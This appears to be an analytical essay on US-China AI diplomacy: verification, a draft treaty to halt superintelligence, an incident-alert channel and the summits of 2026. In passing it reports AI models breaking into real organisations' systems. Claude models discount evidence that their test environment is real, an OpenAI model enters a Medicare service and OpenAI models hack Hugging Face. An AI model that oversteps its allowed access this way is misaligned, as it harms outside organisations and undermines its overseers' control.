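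| Shared infrastructure | Yes, since computers and software have many uses | Sometimes | Yes, through tampering or misuse |
| Evaluations | Yes, through ways of getting more out of a model | Yes, in tests of cyber or weapons skills | Yes, if testers get special access to models |

A test can reveal how to make a model more capable. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" brought out better answers. This helps testers discover what a model can do, but it also helps anyone who wants a better model.

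Cold War rivals set encouraging precedents for sharing safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The design was simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. In 1988 each country's scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to try out methods for checking a treaty. Brundage and Werner suggest something similar for AI, in which each side would track the other's use of computing power.

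Joint work on verification is the most useful of the four areas, because neither government will trust equipment that only the other has designed. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the equipment openly and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws. Openness also carries a risk, because research on verification could help people evade it, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns.

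Scientists have found it easier to agree on what to study. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, produced a nonbinding list of priorities for safety research. Rivals would give up little by acting on some of these, such as shared reporting of serious cyber incidents. Others, such as harder tests of AI's hacking abilities, are the kind of work that Bucknall and colleagues consider risky to share.

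### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

MIRI's draft of November 2025 shows what a full halt might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people go on using existing AI. These are its limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
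| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars |
| Further training of existing models, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban would cover models trained with much less computing than developers now use. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the computing the treaty would allow. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips, because these would let developers build ever stronger models within the limits.

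Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions" against a violator, including cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

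This threat is credible against a small country but much less so against the United States or China, for the same reasons that critics doubt mutual sabotage would work. The inspection rules also favour those two, because a surprise inspection needs unanimous approval from an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of itself. The Biological Weapons Convention had the same weakness. Blocking an inspection would at least alarm the other side, and each country would still have its own intelligence.

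Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. They also raise the objection that a country could easily break out of the agreement if its chips were left in place. By their figures, a country that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in South Korean law, in 12 days. Training at that scale wouldn't necessarily produce a superintelligence, but other countries would have little time to do anything except attack.

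The draft is also becoming outdated. It allows people to run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, but models have improved a great deal since then. Scher and colleagues warn that once existing models can automate AI research, a treaty must control how people use them as well as how developers train new ones, and use is harder to check.

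Another objection is that the treaty would concentrate power. Two governments could amend it without anyone else's consent, monitor researchers' employment and place auditors inside companies. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near and its owners could control it. If it is far off, the treaty would create surveillance powers now to prevent a distant danger. Baker and colleagues suggest safeguards such as monitoring only large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

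### From incident warnings to a halt

The trust that an agreement requires depends on how much a state would lose if it complied and its rival cheated. This ranking is a rough judgement based on the checks available now:

| Agreement | What a state risks if its rival cheats | What it needs to check | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of serious incidents | Admitting its own accidents and hearing of none | Very little | Low |
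| Exchange of safety practices | Sharing more than it learns | Very little | Low |
| Joint work on verification | Relying on equipment with hidden flaws | The equipment | Fairly low |
| Notice of large training runs and data centres | Showing its rival what to spy on or attack | Whether the declarations are complete | Moderate |
| Safety tests before release | Falling behind a rival that skips them | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Fairly high |
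| A cap on training | Losing its lead | Chips, data centres and training runs | High |
| A halt that includes research | Losing the race | All of these, and researchers too | Very high |

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the two governments should for now aim only to exchange safety practices. Officials and technical experts would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks. Neither side would make concessions, and export controls and China's open-weight models would stay off the agenda. Each government would adopt only the precautions it already thought sensible.

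This is realistic, but it can't stop a race because it restrains only those who already want to be restrained. It may be most useful as preparation, since regular meetings could produce draft agreements for leaders to sign after a crisis, as the test-ban talks had by 1963.

MIRI's draft also includes a gradual route that starts with joint declarations and secure communication lines, moves to advance notice of training runs, and ends with binding limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the START treaty of 1991, in which the superpowers agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces, perhaps the closest precedent for such limits. START took nine years of intermittent talks. Negotiators may not have that long with AI, because the number of hidden chips grows and each chip can do more every year. The technical work on verification should start before governments trust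 each other enough to use it.

### What other states could add

An agreement between only the United States and China would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both countries stopped, a developer elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years.

Several other countries are essential to the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two of the three producers of fast memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The Netherlands and South Korea could refuse to supply buyers who don't accept tracking. This would give them more influence over AI than most countries have over nuclear weapons, though their influence over China would shrink as it learns to make its own chips.

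Taiwan's participation would be awkward, because Beijing doesn't recognise it as a state. But Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

Neutral countries could host the trusted data centres where inspectors rerun samples of each side's work. They could also host some of the rivals' chips and seize them if the owner left the agreement. The network of national AI safety institutes is a less obvious intermediary because China was not a founding member.

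Other states could also weaken the two leading countries' veto over inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it, so the accused country can't block it alone. An AI treaty could copy this rule, but the United States and China might refuse to sign on those terms. The rule is also untested, because no state has ever requested a surprise inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.

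## What AI incidents have changed between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, the kind of agreement that needs the least trust. That same year, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Diplomacy between the two countries is therefore a test of the claim that a shared threat unites rivals. If the claim is true, the incidents should have led the two governments to do something they would not otherwise have done.

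### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments began discussing AI while Joe Biden was president. In November 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Two weeks later Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their officials should hold talks on AI.

The officials met only once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. But that November, Biden and Xi declared in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already promised this, but it was new for China. Washington and Beijing both published the pledge.

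| Date | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, California | Agreement to hold talks |
| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | Complaints from both sides, no second round |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Humans to control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to start a new dialogue |
| September 2026 | Trade negotiators, New York | First session, and an American proposal for incident alerts |
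| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Agreement on a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Humans to take part in major military decisions, according to Washington |

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Fudan CGAIG (2026), a research centre in Shanghai, thought the summit had helped make dealings over AI more pragmatic. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* quotes specialists who were less sure that the new channels would lead to much.

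On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed an AI incident alert system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Beijing accepted within a week, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel seventh. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

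*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The American text calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue is not specifically about machines far more capable than people. The Chinese text uses "AI", although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on "super intelligence".

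### Who would answer, and about what?

Washington and Beijing have so far told the public much less about their incident channel than is known about its famous precedent, the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

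Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue for November, but by the 17th they had announced no date, and by early December there was no public report that it had taken place. They may regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised round, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. But Trump and Xi had only about an hour there to discuss everything, hardly enough time to settle what should trigger an alert.

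Who staffs the channel matters because China has refused to use such lines before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. A line between technical agencies might work better than one between politicians, because engineers could ask factual questions without first deciding on a political response.

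The threshold for an alert is harder to settle. Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. If criminals downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it to attack an American port, China might not know about the attack, or might not regard it as an incident involving its own model.

Washington may not always know about American accidents either. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's government did not learn of the breach until September. An American ally had to wait three months, so Beijing has little reason to expect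 a prompt warning.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an intrusion from American computers disrupts Chinese hospitals, and Beijing thinks it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Washington would warn Beijing after 90 percent of accidents, and would send a false warning to disguise 30 percent of attacks. A warning then lowers the probability that the intrusion was an attack from 50 to 25 percent, while silence raises it to 87.5 percent.

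If American companies told their government about only half their accidents, Washington could warn Beijing of at most 45 percent of all the accidents. The probability of an attack would then be 40 percent after a warning and 56 percent after silence, so Beijing would learn little from either. The danger arises when Beijing wrongly believes that American companies report everything. It could then take silence as near-proof of an attack when Washington hadn't heard about the accident. A channel between governments therefore needs rules that make companies report to their own government quickly.

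Christopher LaRoche has a related worry. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, he argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with small exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. These would at least let the people at each end of the line get to know each other before an emergency.

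### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The day after the Shenzhen summit of 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

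This would go well beyond the Lima pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese accounts of the meeting don't mention it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report adds that Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Both governments published the Lima pledge in 2024, so Beijing's silence this time is a reason for caution. Xi may have agreed with a general remark that Bessent then presented as a commitment.

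The pledge is loose, even if both leaders meant it. An officer who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation counts as "involved". Bessent did not define a major military action, so it is unclear whether a large cyberattack would qualify. Neither side could easily check whether a person had approved the other's strike. The pledge might still be useful inside each country, because officers who oppose automating a command system could cite their own president.

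Public promises about war have a poor record when nothing else supports them. Croucher (2026) recalls in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council affirmed in January 2022 that nobody could win a nuclear war. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began to hint that it might use nuclear weapons.

### Competition in the same week

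The latest American limits on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, came on 16 November, three days before the two leaders met. A government can sensibly restrict a rival's access to chips and warn it about accidents at the same time, much as the superpowers kept building missiles after installing the hotline. But the restrictions make China less likely to accept anything more demanding.

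Trump has also repeatedly rejected rules on AI. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would refuse any "globalist scheme" to control it. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026)). In Shenzhen he again opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology, though he accepted that its harmful elements needed careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

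Trump was probably wrong about China's position. In July Beijing launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and Xi has called for shared rules and technical standards. Roytburg notes that this lets China present itself as the responsible party. Nobody has asked Beijing to accept a limit on its own best models, and these steps don't show that it would.

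Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. A lead may help against misuse if defenders can use the more capable model, because it can find the holes in a network before attackers do.

Last summer OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that when his staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them. The staff used an open Chinese model instead.

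### Which danger do the governments mean?

American and Chinese officials have named several dangers from AI, and they have proposed a different response to each:

| Danger | Who has named it | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists using powerful models | Bessent, May 2026 | A protocol to keep the models away from them |
| Cyberattacks with Chinese models | Bessent, November 2026 | Keep the American lead |
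| Accidents | Both governments, September 2026 | The incident channel |
| Misunderstanding between the two countries | Bessent, November 2026 | The dialogue |
| Machines making military decisions | Biden and Xi in 2024, Bessent in 2026 | Keep humans involved |
| Loss of control | Xi, September and November 2026 | Communication and coordination |

Loss of control is the clearest shared threat, but the response to it is vaguer than the responses to the others. When Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, he might mean that people must be able to stop a system that resists them, that officers should approve strikes, or that the Communist Party should control what AI tells the public. The November *Qiushi* article, which warned of AI with goals of its own, makes the first meaning more plausible than it would have been a year ago.

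Bessent has come closest to proposing a practical measure. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Pre-release tests could reveal early signs that a model might escape control. But China's public summary of the dialogue mentions only "risks and benefits", so Beijing may have a different agenda.

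The break-ins of 2026 fall between accidents and loss of control. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation but had connected them to the internet by mistake, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged their behaviour reckless and misaligned. People could still stop the models, so this was not a full loss of control. But the cases showed that a developer can set a model a task and fail to notice that it is attacking outside organisations.

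### What moved the two governments?

The break-ins can't explain why the talks began, because Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue in mid-May, before the incidents became public. Anthropic began disclosing its cases at the end of July, and Australia heard about the Medicare breach only in September.

The incidents may have changed what the talks were about. In May Bessent spoke of terrorists getting hold of the best models. By September he was proposing that each government report trouble with its own country's models, which is what we would expect if the summer's events had worried him. Only the timing supports this reading, because in public he has justified the channel by citing shared risks and misunderstandings in general.

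The growth in cyberattacks is a weaker explanation for the September agreement because most of it came too late. In late November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were using cheap open models or buying illicit access to closed ones. These attacks could have influenced the leaders in Shenzhen, but their meeting there produced the least on AI.

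American developers also asked governments to act. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urging the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

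On 23 September Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council. According to Roytburg, Amodei wanted countries to begin with agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then learn to verify each other's promises and finally build a global alert system. Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

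Bessent had proposed the incident channel three days before these speeches, so they did not inspire it. The companies' earlier warnings could have influenced him, but if so, he acted on only part of them. The two governments began with alerts, the last step in Amodei's plan, and passed over verification and any slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait is shorter than the likely American lead of four to nine months, so Washington could probably impose it without China's consent. But David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

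Trade explains more about how the talks happened. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the September session was part of the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI despite the earlier Geneva meeting, presumably because it was the first under the trade arrangement. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argued in May that Beijing was trying to extend the trade truce, buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. Talking about AI safety is an easy way to keep an American president in a good mood. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September.

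However, trade bargaining doesn't explain why Washington, the side with the chips, proposed the alerts. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the dialogue would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. If China got no chips in return, each side probably saw some value in the channel itself. Experts quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also saw room to cooperate on cybersecurity, where both countries are vulnerable, despite American accusations that China steals AI technology.

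The leaders' wish for calmer relations was probably the most important condition. The Geneva talks stopped after one round when relations were poor, while the talks of 2026 have continued under a truce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. The two sets of talks aren't a clean comparison, since AI systems were also much less alarming in 2024. But the autumn offers a second comparison. Cyberattacks increased between September and November while relations stayed warm, and the only new step on AI reported in that time was a pledge that China has not confirmed.

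Better relations therefore seem to have made the talks possible, and the incidents may have helped decide their subject. This modestly supports the claim that a shared threat can unite states. Neither government has given up any capability, and two states in a plain prisoner's dilemma could have reached the same agreement, because giving a warning requires little sacrifice.

The arrangement also depends on politics that could change quickly. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which offers little reassurance about their successors. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful, and told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level and military contacts suggested an effort to make the stability last (ABC News' *China and the US agree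 to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

### Will binding rules have to wait for a crisis?

Chatham House expects that lasting rules on AI may come only after a crisis. In 2026, small incidents led to a small, non-binding agreement, which fits this view reasonably well but doesn't prove it. The view is also hard to disprove, because supporters can say that any accident that didn't lead to rules wasn't bad enough. The nuclear record gives some reason for doubt, because the superpowers first limited their long-range missiles a decade after their worst crisis.

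A crisis would also tend to produce rules about whatever had just gone wrong. If an AI agent shut down hospitals in both countries, governments would probably tighten network security and restrict access to models that are good at hacking. They might not regulate the training of more capable systems, even if the same underlying fault could one day cause people to lose control of a superintelligence. The first serious failure might also leave governments unable to write rules afterwards.

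Waiting is therefore a poor plan, even if Chatham House is right about how politicians behave. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials could agree now on what to report and how to preserve evidence. They could perhaps also draft limits for leaders to sign after a disaster, as the test-ban negotiators had done before the Cuban missile crisis.

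### When the rival gets the blame

An AI disaster could also drive the two countries apart, as COVID-19 did, and the origin of a cyberattack would be even easier to dispute than that of a virus. Investigators might trace the attack to a Chinese model that someone in a third country was running on rented American servers. Each government could then emphasize whichever of these facts suited it.

Officials already emphasize some AI dangers over others. American companies' models carried out the best-documented break-ins of 2026, yet after Shenzhen, Bessent stressed the danger from Chinese models. He may be right that criminals use them, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But an American who heard only his account would conclude that the answer was to stay ahead of China, though staying ahead would not have protected Hugging Face or Australia's Medicare service.

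Blame is most likely when the origin of an incident is unclear and the country responsible stays silent. A quick admission would expose a company and its secrets and give the rival a propaganda victory. Only the country making the admission would suffer these harms, though both would benefit from avoiding a war. Because American companies have the most capable models, Washington may well be the first to have to decide whether to admit responsibility.
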